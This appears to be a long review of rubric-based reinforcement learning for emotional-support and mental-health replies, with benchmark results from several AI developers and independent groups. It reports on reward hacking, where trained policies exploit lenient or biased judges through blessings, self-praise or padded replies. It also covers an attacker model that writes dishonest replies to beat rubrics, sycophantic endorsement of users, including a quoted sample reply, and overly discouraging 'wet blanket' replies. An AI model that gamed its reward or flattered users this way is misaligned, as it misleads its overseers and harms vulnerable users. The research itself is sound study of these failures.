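For evaluation, three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the replies with the same rubrics. On replies from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its errors were mostly in crediting criteria that the replies didn't meet. In science, it wrongly credited a criterion in 19.8% of its decisions and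 wrongly refused one in 4.4%.

To see whether training made use of this generosity, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

With the weak judge, the share of apparent new progress that all three panel models rejected rose over the run from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the smaller policy.

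Training with the weak judge still helped at first. On HealthBench, which a separate model graded, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so a developer who watched only those scores would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

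Running a panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write replies, and measured how much less likely it was to write the same replies without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Developers can use this measure to decide when to stop training, but not to judge whether the rubric rewards the right things.

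The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of replies graded by medical and science experts, the strong judge and the panel's members each scored roughly 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The weak judge scored about 75. Some of the exploitation measured under the strong judge may therefore reflect the panel's errors, though requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes this less likely.

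Qwen3-30B-A3B, another judge the researchers considered, wrongly credited a criterion in 37.1% of its medical decisions. Kardia-R1's judge, Qwen3-8B, is from the same model family. It may not have been as lenient, since recognising empathy is a different task from checking medical content, but the medical error rate is a good reason to compare its marks with a stronger model's.

### Why "shows empathy" is easy to exploit

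Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit though the reply met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the reply left unstated. In the remaining 29.4%, it credited a related idea, or a reply on the right general topic, in place of the specific point required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

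A criterion such as "shows empathy" invites all of these mistakes because it doesn't specify what the reply has to contain. Suppose the policy answers the message about the sister like this:

"I'm so sorry, that must have been incredibly painful. Your feelings are completely valid, and anyone would have snapped after a remark like that. You deserve people who build you up."

This reply meets the wording of the criterion by expressing sympathy and validating the user's feelings, but it fails the criterion's purpose because it shows no understanding of why a remark about the user's job would hurt. It also excuses the screaming and hints that the user would be better off without the sister. A judge could easily mistake the sympathetic words for understanding, or assume that "painful" refers to some insight about the job that the reply never states.

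A more specific criterion might be "identifies why the remark hurt, without treating the hurt as an excuse for screaming". But a judge might give full credit for the first part alone, so splitting it into two criteria would be safer. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, and point to written descriptions of several quality levels as a compromise. For empathy, the lowest level could describe stock sympathy that would fit any message, and the highest could require an accurate account of this user's situation.

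### How soon training finds a judge's bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting one known bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

r = clean score + α · b

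An ordinary judge assigns the clean score using a rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the reply contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus, α, was 0.5 in the main runs. The features were particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases, and the model's praise of its own reply.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. They dated the start of exploitation to the point where the biased reward had pulled away from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring replies. This happened in six of the eight runs, at the following training steps:

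| Planted bias | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Not seen | 68 |
| Particular format | 301 | Not seen |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

How early the policy exploited a feature depended on whether that feature tended to appear in good replies anyway. During the first 60 steps, the blessing phrases were about as common in good medical replies as in bad ones, and the policy exploited them early. Self-praise was more common in bad replies, so learning to do the task well initially discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible, and the pattern also held with larger and smaller bonuses.

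If a judge prefers agreement in emotional support conversations, a model in training would easily discover that preference. Many people who ask for support have done nothing wrong, so a good reply will often agree with them. Training would then strengthen agreement along with the replies' other good qualities. Including more conversations in which the user is at fault should weaken the association between agreement and good replies.

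Agreement is also easy to write, which could help it spread quickly once the policy has found the bias. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words, blessings or self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the required format only 66% of the time. The format was the only feature that spread slowly after exploitation began.

Training with a planted bias led to lower HealthBench scores than training without one. Without a planted bias, training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for blessings, the score rose only to 43.2, and with the bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general test that also uses a language model as judge, some of the biased policies did about as well as the unbiased ones, possibly because that judge also gave higher scores for the same features.

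Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It compares early replies with late ones, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, and checks how often the shortcut appears. It has access to the rubrics and the overall reward but not the separate clean score. Across the six runs, the best version's estimate of the start was off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. The agent doesn't repair the reward, and the researchers tested it only on runs with one strong, planted bias. A gradual drift towards agreement, mixed with real improvements in empathy, might be much harder to spot.

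### Higher rubric scores and worse replies

The second problem that Mahmoud and colleagues studied persisted even with a stronger judge. They gave the three panel models pairs of medical replies, one from the original model and one from the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy's reply for 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the original model's reply for 78.4% when judging without it. The same three models made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability cannot explain the reversal.

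Without the rubric, the panel rated the replies from 1 to 7 as follows:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while less than 9% penalised errors or other unwanted content. The policy could therefore score higher by adding material, and the average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of "contains this" criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria they met on errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

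Safety disclaimers increased the most. Replies met 25.6% of the criteria for them before training and 60.4% afterwards, yet the panel's rating for safety fell slightly. A rubric for emotional support could easily have the same effect if it rewarded every mention of professional help. The policy might learn to add a helpline number to every reply, even when someone only wanted to talk about a bad day at work.

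A stronger judge reduced the damage. GPT-5.4 rated overall quality in medicine 2.26 points lower after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. But even in the best of the four runs, the trained model's replies won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model's when the judge had no rubric.

The instructions for these comparisons may have exaggerated the decline. Under them, the panel had to pay special attention to factual errors and rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate reply. That is sensible for medicine, but it counts against the kind of reply that the training had produced. No doctors compared the replies as a whole, and the link between the rubrics' composition and the decline is a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing whether the composition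 caused the decline by changing the weights or adding criteria for specific faults.

Models for emotional dialogue do not necessarily go wrong by writing longer replies, and Kardia-R1's are short. The general problem is still relevant because a judge can find validation in a reply, but has to notice a fault to check that the reply avoids unjustified endorsement.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

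People often ask questions that nobody can honestly answer with certainty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics written by language models would reward made-up answers to such questions. Each of its 169 tasks pairs a small set of documents with a question they cannot settle. A hidden certificate lists what an honest reply must acknowledge and which claims the evidence does not support.

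In the test, a language model first writes a rubric from the question and documents, without any hint that the question is unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes a reply designed to score as highly as possible, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores this reply and a prepared honest one against the rubric, and Claude Opus 5 checks the designed reply against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the designed reply violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one.

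In one example, the question required a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no prevention trials and gave no such probability. One criterion in the generated rubric still awarded full marks for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. A reply giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest reply explaining that the documents gave no basis for a probability scored 36.

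Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. The exploitation rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. It rose to between 36% and 98% on 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed on them. The attacker never exploited rubrics based on the certificates on those 45 tasks. So a rubric can resist this kind of attack, at least from this attacker, but its author has to know in advance what an honest reply would concede.

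The researchers added an instruction for the model writing the rubric to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, but this general advice did not stop exploitation. On the difficult tasks, exploitation fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons.

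The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on which model checks the certificates. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checking model for one set of 45 rubrics and replies, the rates were 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. The benchmark also involves no reinforcement learning. The attacker is given the rubric, whereas a policy in training is usually affected by it only through scores. The test therefore shows that a dishonest reply can score highly, but not that training would produce one.

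Users in emotional conversations ask similar questions, such as "Does my sister hate me now?", which one account of an argument cannot settle. A criterion such as "offers clear reassurance" would favour "Of course she doesn't" over a reply that admits the uncertainty and helps the user work out how to talk to her. The benchmark's closed sets of documents are much tidier than a user's account of a family argument, so we can infer little from its exploitation rates about how often models would exploit such a criterion.

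### Rubric Dropout

Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting, in which the policy learns the quirks of one particular rubric instead of the quality that the rubric stands for. A common remedy for overfitting in neural networks is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, apply the same idea to the criteria. At each step, they leave out a random selection and calculate the reward from the rest:

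r = (m₁w₁c₁ + … + m_k w_k c_k) / (m₁w₁ + … + m_k w_k)

This is the usual weighted average, except that m is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The method always keeps at least three criteria, and it uses the same ones for all replies to a prompt so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then evaluated them on separate benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for this model.

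| Field and method | Peak score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline in scores after the peak. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. A developer who can occasionally check scores with a strong judge might therefore do nearly as well by stopping training at the peak. The training judge also continued to credit too many criteria. In medicine, the share of criteria that it credited and the stronger judge rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. The results come from one run per setting.

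Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, such as "uses clear language" and "is easy to understand". If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped in only 25% of steps, and in the rest at least one still rewards the same shortcut. A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria together, which further improved the scores given by the stronger judge in both fields and at every model size.

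Dropout doesn't help if the full rubric omits honesty, because every random selection will omit it too. It might also weaken honesty when only one criterion covers it. The version of the sister example with honesty has four criteria, so dropout could remove only one at a time. Whenever it removed honesty, the endorsing reply would score 14 points and the warm reply that names the fault would score 13. In a group containing only those two replies, GRPO would reward this one-point win as strongly as the honest reply's 18-to-14 win under the full rubric. A developer could avoid this by exempting honesty from dropout.

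### Repairing rubrics before training

A pitfall criterion helps only if its author foresees how the policy will fail. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method meant to find those failures before training begins. A language model attacks a draft rubric by writing a reply that gets full marks despite a serious defect. A separate judge then checks that the defect is real and substantially lowers the reply's quality.

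Another model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the bad reply loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. Each criterion must also check a single requirement, which should make it harder for a judge to give full credit for a partial answer. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

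In one example, a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, and the repaired version also checks its location. An equivalent attack on a rubric for emotional support might produce a warm reply that excuses the screaming, and the repair might add a criterion about the harm to the sister.

The repaired rubrics were 77.1% accurate at picking the better of two replies across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics generated directly and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing actual bad replies. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gains did not come from making the rubrics longer.

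The researchers then used rubrics for 2,000 general user queries to train three small models. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, including all the comparisons that adjusted for length or style. This suggests that RubricArmor didn't merely teach the models to write longer or more heavily formatted replies. The evidence about reward hacking is indirect because, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues' work, the main experiments didn't track exploitation during training.

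RubricArmor relies on a judge to confirm defects, and its developers warn that the judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric. For emotional support, the judge would have to classify unjustified endorsement as a serious defect, though even clinicians sometimes disagree about which reply is best. If the judge rated the endorsing reply as kind and appropriate, it would reject the attack, and the gap would stay in the rubric.

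### Making a reward model readable

Developers can attack a written rubric because they can read it, which they cannot do with a reward model. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI called ARGO, which searches for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices. A language model proposes rubrics, a judge uses each one to compare pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning favours the rubrics under which the judge agrees most closely with the reward model. The aim is to find the rubric that minimises

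E[KL(P_RM(y₁ beats y₂), P_judge(y₁ beats y₂ | rubric))]

where y₁ and y₂ are two replies to the same prompt, P_RM is the reward model's probability of preferring the first, and P_judge is the judge's. The average E is over many such pairs.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the ordinary users' model rewards replies that match the user's tone and affirm their sentiment. It also favors "taking the user's premise as valid rather than questioning it". The rubric for the experts' model emphasizes accuracy and following instructions more, and discourages validation that doesn't fit the context.

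This is the most direct evidence here that a reward learned from preferences can favour agreement. For the person who screamed at their sister, accepting the premise would mean agreeing that the sister was to blame. The preferences came from general chat, though. The two groups also saw different prompts and replies, so differences between the people may not fully explain the contrast between the rubrics.

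The written rubric is only an approximation. For the ordinary users' model, the rubrics reached about 76% agreement on held-out test pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The rubric could omit a preference that matters mainly in rare conversations, such as those with someone in crisis, without changing that figure much. Sodhi and colleagues also note that one rubric for a whole domain can be too coarse when preferences vary within it.

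ARGO makes a suspect preference visible, so a developer could delete the rubric line about accepting the user's premise, or add one that rewards questioning the premise when the facts warrant it. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether such an edit would produce a better policy. They propose training a policy with the edited rubric and measuring whether the unwanted behaviour declines without new problems.

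## ChatGPT's clinician-reviewed standards for sensitive conversations

Developers can also ask clinicians what a good reply looks like and turn their answers into written standards. By August 2025, OpenAI had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on rubrics for judging long conversations, according to *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). That October, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and later that month it published automated scores and clinicians' ratings for the new version. Both improved, by very different amounts, but neither measured whether users were better off.

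### How OpenAI wrote and used its guides

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process. OpenAI maps the kinds of harm that could occur, then measures them with tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts in mental health and safety review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then trains the model further and changes the product. Finally, it measures the results and repeats the work where necessary.

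The standards are detailed guides, which OpenAI calls "taxonomies". They describe the features of sensitive conversations and of desired and undesired replies, so they could work much like a rubric. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the research. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated the safety of replies from different models, analysed them, or gave general advice.

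OpenAI says that the guides "help us teach the model" but does not disclose whether they supply a reinforcement-learning reward. It could instead have fine-tuned the model on the clinicians' ideal replies, or combined the two methods. We therefore can't credit the improvements to rubric-based reinforcement learning. If the same judge supplied the reward and graded the tests, the model may also have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which could inflate its test scores.

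### What the guides cover

The first area is psychosis and mania, including isolated delusions. The second is self-harm and suicide, where the model should detect indirect hints as well as explicit statements. The third is emotional reliance, which covers attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations, but not ordinary enjoyment of talking to a chatbot.

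OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million people. The estimates are rough because even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the signs are this rare.

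In one published example, ChatGPT validates a user's feelings without endorsing their belief that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply acknowledges that the user is scared and under stress, then states that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It also suggests breathing and grounding exercises, encourages the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust, and asks what feels most frightening.

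The person who screamed at their sister would probably fall outside all three areas, because they have shown no sign of delusion, suicidal thoughts or attachment to the chatbot. A model could follow these guides well and still endorse people in everyday conflicts.

### Two measurements of the October update

OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations in each area. An automated grader compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5, while clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The numbers in brackets are the sample sizes for the clinicians' ratings, and their sum matches OpenAI's total of more than 1,800 replies.

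| Area | Automated compliance, August GPT-5 | Automated compliance, October GPT-5 | Clinicians: reduction in undesired replies from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% (677) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% (630) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% (507) |

We can compare the automated scores with the clinicians' ratings by converting them to reductions in non-compliance. In mental health, non-compliance fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The reductions were 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. These are much larger than the clinicians' figures, but the two sets have different starting points.

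The clinicians' published comparison doesn't include the August model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement they saw came from the October update. Suppose they disliked 50 out of 100 replies from GPT-4o and 30 out of 100 from the new model, a 40% reduction. If they would have disliked 60 of the August model's replies, the October update halved the number, but if they would have disliked 35, it reduced the number by only 14%.

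The different baselines may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that also held in these tests, the new model's improvement should look larger against GPT-4o than against the August GPT-5, but it looks smaller in all three areas. The clinicians probably applied a different, perhaps stricter, standard than the automated grader, or saw different conversations.

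The way OpenAI chose the test conversations is another likely cause. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its automated tests around cases where existing models had fallen short. If a teacher makes an exam entirely from questions that one student got wrong, a second student of equal ability will usually do better on it. This kind of selection partly explains the August model's low scores and some of the apparent gain.

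"Compliance" may also be a weaker standard than it sounds. For two of the areas, the addendum reports almost the same scores as the main announcement, rising from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. The addendum's scores are the share of replies without content that OpenAI's policies disallow. If these are the same results, as seems likely, a reply could pass by avoiding forbidden content without helping the user much. For self-harm, the addendum scores intent (up from 87.4% to 93.3%) and instructions (up from 80.5% to 89.0%) separately, and neither pair matches the 77% and 91% in the main announcement.

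OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real conversations fell by 65% for mental health, 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. This is useful evidence that the change wasn't confined to artificial tests, but OpenAI still judged those replies by its own guides. It published no measurements of whether users later felt less distressed, contacted a doctor or spent more time with friends. Showing that users benefit would require measuring such outcomes, because a reply can meet every requirement in the guide and still leave a frightened person more frightened.

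### What disagreement between clinicians does to a reward

Clinicians reviewing the replies agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71–77% of cases. Some of this agreement would occur by luck. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the clinicians agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. If half the replies were undesirable and chance agreement were 50%, then 71% agreement would give a value of (0.71 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42 and 77% would give 0.54, both of which indicate moderate agreement at best.

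The corrected value depends heavily on the share of replies that clinicians found undesirable. If they labelled 20% of replies undesirable, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI gives the reduction in undesired replies but not this share, so we can't calculate the actual kappa.

How disagreement between clinicians affects a reward depends on why they disagree. Suppose first that half the replies are good and half bad, and that clinicians make independent mistakes. Agreement of 71–77% would then mean that each clinician is right about 82–87% of the time. If one clinician marked a good reply and a bad reply as desirable or undesirable, the good reply would get the better mark 68–75% of the time, and the bad reply would get it only 2–3% of the time. In the remaining cases the two would tie, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. Random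 mistakes would therefore mostly slow training. Taking the majority view of three clinicians would raise accuracy to about 92–95%.

Disagreements of principle are harder to resolve. Suppose 60% of clinicians want ChatGPT to contradict a delusion immediately, and 40% want it to ask about the experience first. If each clinician gives 1 to the preferred reply and 0 to the other, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. Training will favour immediate contradiction, and without a KL penalty or some other restraint, it could continue until the policy almost never asks first, even though 40% of clinicians prefer that. More ratings would not prevent this, because they would only measure the majority's preference more precisely.

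If clinicians could instead approve as many replies as they liked, a cautious third reply that 70% of them found acceptable would beat both, even if nobody thought it was the best. The result could be a sensible compromise or bland replies that few people object to.

Reasonable clinicians might disagree about OpenAI's own example of how ChatGPT should respond to emotional reliance. A user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT says that the user deserves connection with others too, but also says "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud". One clinician might consider this a kind way to keep an isolated person talking, while another might worry that it encourages the habit the reply is meant to discourage.

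A written guide can settle such questions in advance, and an automated grader can then apply the answers consistently. But consistent grading doesn't show that the guide's answers are right. Even with a compliance score of 92%, many clinicians could dislike some of the replies that passed.

### TrustMH-Bench

OpenAI defined both the desired behaviour and the tests for it. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, provide an independent account of what trustworthiness means in mental health. Their benchmark has eight dimensions:

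- Reliability: knowing about mental health and applying that knowledge when recognising emotions, diagnosing problems and supporting users.
- Crisis identification and escalation: recognising urgent danger and moving from ordinary support to urgent help.
- Safety: resisting prompts designed to produce harmful replies.
- Fairness: giving equally good support to different demographic groups.
- Privacy: protecting sensitive information.
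- Robustness: maintaining quality when a user's message contains errors or other disturbances.
- Anti-sycophancy: upholding facts and professional standards when a user's opinions or emotions push the other way.
- Ethics: following the professional ethics of clinical psychology and keeping appropriate boundaries.

The researchers tested six general models and six specialised ones, using GPT-4.1 as the main judge of written replies. GPT-5.1 ranked first for emotional support, assessing the severity of suicide risk and deciding when to escalate, but GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, was the most accurate at identifying the type of crisis. Most models frequently classified violent thoughts as no crisis.

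For sycophancy, Xiong and colleagues calculated how often a model declined to endorse what the user wanted:

rejection rate = replies that decline to endorse the user / all replies

About half the models rejected fewer than 50% of the prompts in a set of statements about harmful or irresponsible actions. GPT-4o-mini rejected 36.0%, and Simpsybot, a specialised mental health model, rejected 35.4%. The rate measures only whether the model withheld its endorsement, so a harsh rejection counts as much as a tactful one. A developer who used this rate as a reward would need a separate criterion for warmth.

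Simpsybot also has a serious weakness that its average score doesn't show. It chose the right option in 73.6% of ethical dilemmas, near the top of the usual range of 60–75%, but its reasoning scored lowest of all the models on doing good and avoiding harm. The specialised models did relatively well in supportive conversation but worse than the general ones at handling crises. Two of them, Simpsybot and SoulChat2, refused only about 70% of adversarial prompts. Training on supportive dialogue may have contributed to this, as it may have with Kardia-R1, but differences in model size are another likely cause, since Meditron3 did much better at crisis tasks with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

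The general models had serious faults too. Their replies typically leaked private information in more than half of the relevant tests, compared with over 40% for specialised models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall emotional support score fell from 4.59 to 1.92 out of 5 as the researchers altered the users' messages more heavily, while the specialised models declined more gradually. GPT-5.1 did better on fairness, with scores that varied by 0.02 to 0.04 points across demographic groups, compared with 0.289 for the specialised model PsycoLLM.

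GPT-5.1's lead in emotional support deserves some caution because its developer also made the judge, and the two models may reflect similar standards for what good support sounds like. The multiple-choice and classification results don't have this problem.

### Later results from OpenAI

OpenAI repeated its tests within weeks, and some of the October gains shrank or disappeared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the August model 68.8% for emotional reliance, compared with 50.7% in the October addendum. The October model's score hardly changed, so its advantage fell from 47 points to 30. For self-harm intent, the October addendum reported a rise from 87.4% to 93.3%, but both versions scored 89.3% in the November tests, so the earlier gain is weak evidence that the October model was safer. OpenAI had warned that the new tests for mental health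 and emotional reliance might change.

The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, was designed to be more conversational. It scored 88.3% for mental health and 94.5% for emotional reliance, down from the October model's 94.4% and 98.6%. A chattier style could encourage attachment, although many other things changed between the models. Early measurements with real users suggested that the new model did slightly worse on emotional reliance but slightly better on mental health, both with low statistical confidence.

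GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons for longer before it answers, fell from 81.2% to 78.5% on emotional reliance in the difficult test conversations, but measurements with real users showed an improvement with high confidence. OpenAI explains that the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. They therefore measure whether a model can recover from a bad start, which most real users won't need it to do.

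Long conversations are a particular concern because safeguards can weaken over many messages. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of ChatGPT recommending a suicide hotline when a user first mentions their intent, but eventually giving an answer that breaks its rules. The company later built tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and tries to lead the model into a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the percentage of the model's messages that complied with policy:

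| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Progress was uneven. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in all three areas. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026, had the best mental health score but the worst self-harm score of the models tested.

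These percentages are for individual replies, and a conversation contains many replies. If each of ten replies independently had an 85.6% chance of complying, the chance that at least one would break the rules would be 1 − 0.856¹⁰, or about 79%. Bad replies probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower the share of affected conversations. The simulated users are also deliberately difficult. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new replies in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that only about 0.02% of replies would break the mental health policy, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5.

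In September 2026, OpenAI renamed its main measure the "safe completion rate" in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The measure covers the model's actions as well as its replies, and OpenAI cautions against comparing it directly with scores in earlier cards. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety evaluations, and better on a new test of emotional reliance for users under 18. The card mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning as part of OpenAI's alignment work, but doesn't connect them to emotional conversations.

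OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It is meant to cover a wider range of needs than emergencies alone, and OpenAI mentions difficult relationships and everyday stress among the reasons people turn to AI. The argument with the sister would fit here much better than in the three areas from 2025.

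### Anthropic's results

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an account of how it uses model training and product changes to address two related problems: conversations about suicide and self-harm, and sycophancy. Claude is meant to respond with compassion and direct people who are struggling to helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family.

Anthropic usually compares a new model with its predecessor, so the baseline changes with each release. On mental health, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 generally did as well as Opus 4.7 or better. It found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on user well-being, but Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable in conversations about reducing harm. OpenAI uses different tests and policies, so these findings don't establish which company's models are safer.

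Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. These results don't show that one change caused the other, but a reward that penalises agreement could easily produce such replies as a side effect.

### Outside tests in 2026

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. It also consulted child psychiatrists and a paediatrician. ChatGPT failed to direct teenagers to appropriate help in over 25% of the situations that experts had designed to require it, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*. OpenAI disputes that the testing reflects how its safeguards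 work in practice, and suggests that some of the testing may have taken place before all parental controls were active, according to WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety*.

*Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026) reports clearer progress from a larger evaluation, which covered more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions from several companies. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce, a research organisation, had defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

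The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations, which helped make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, because the companies had removed them from their consumer apps. Its figure for GPT-4o may therefore differ from what ordinary ChatGPT users experienced.

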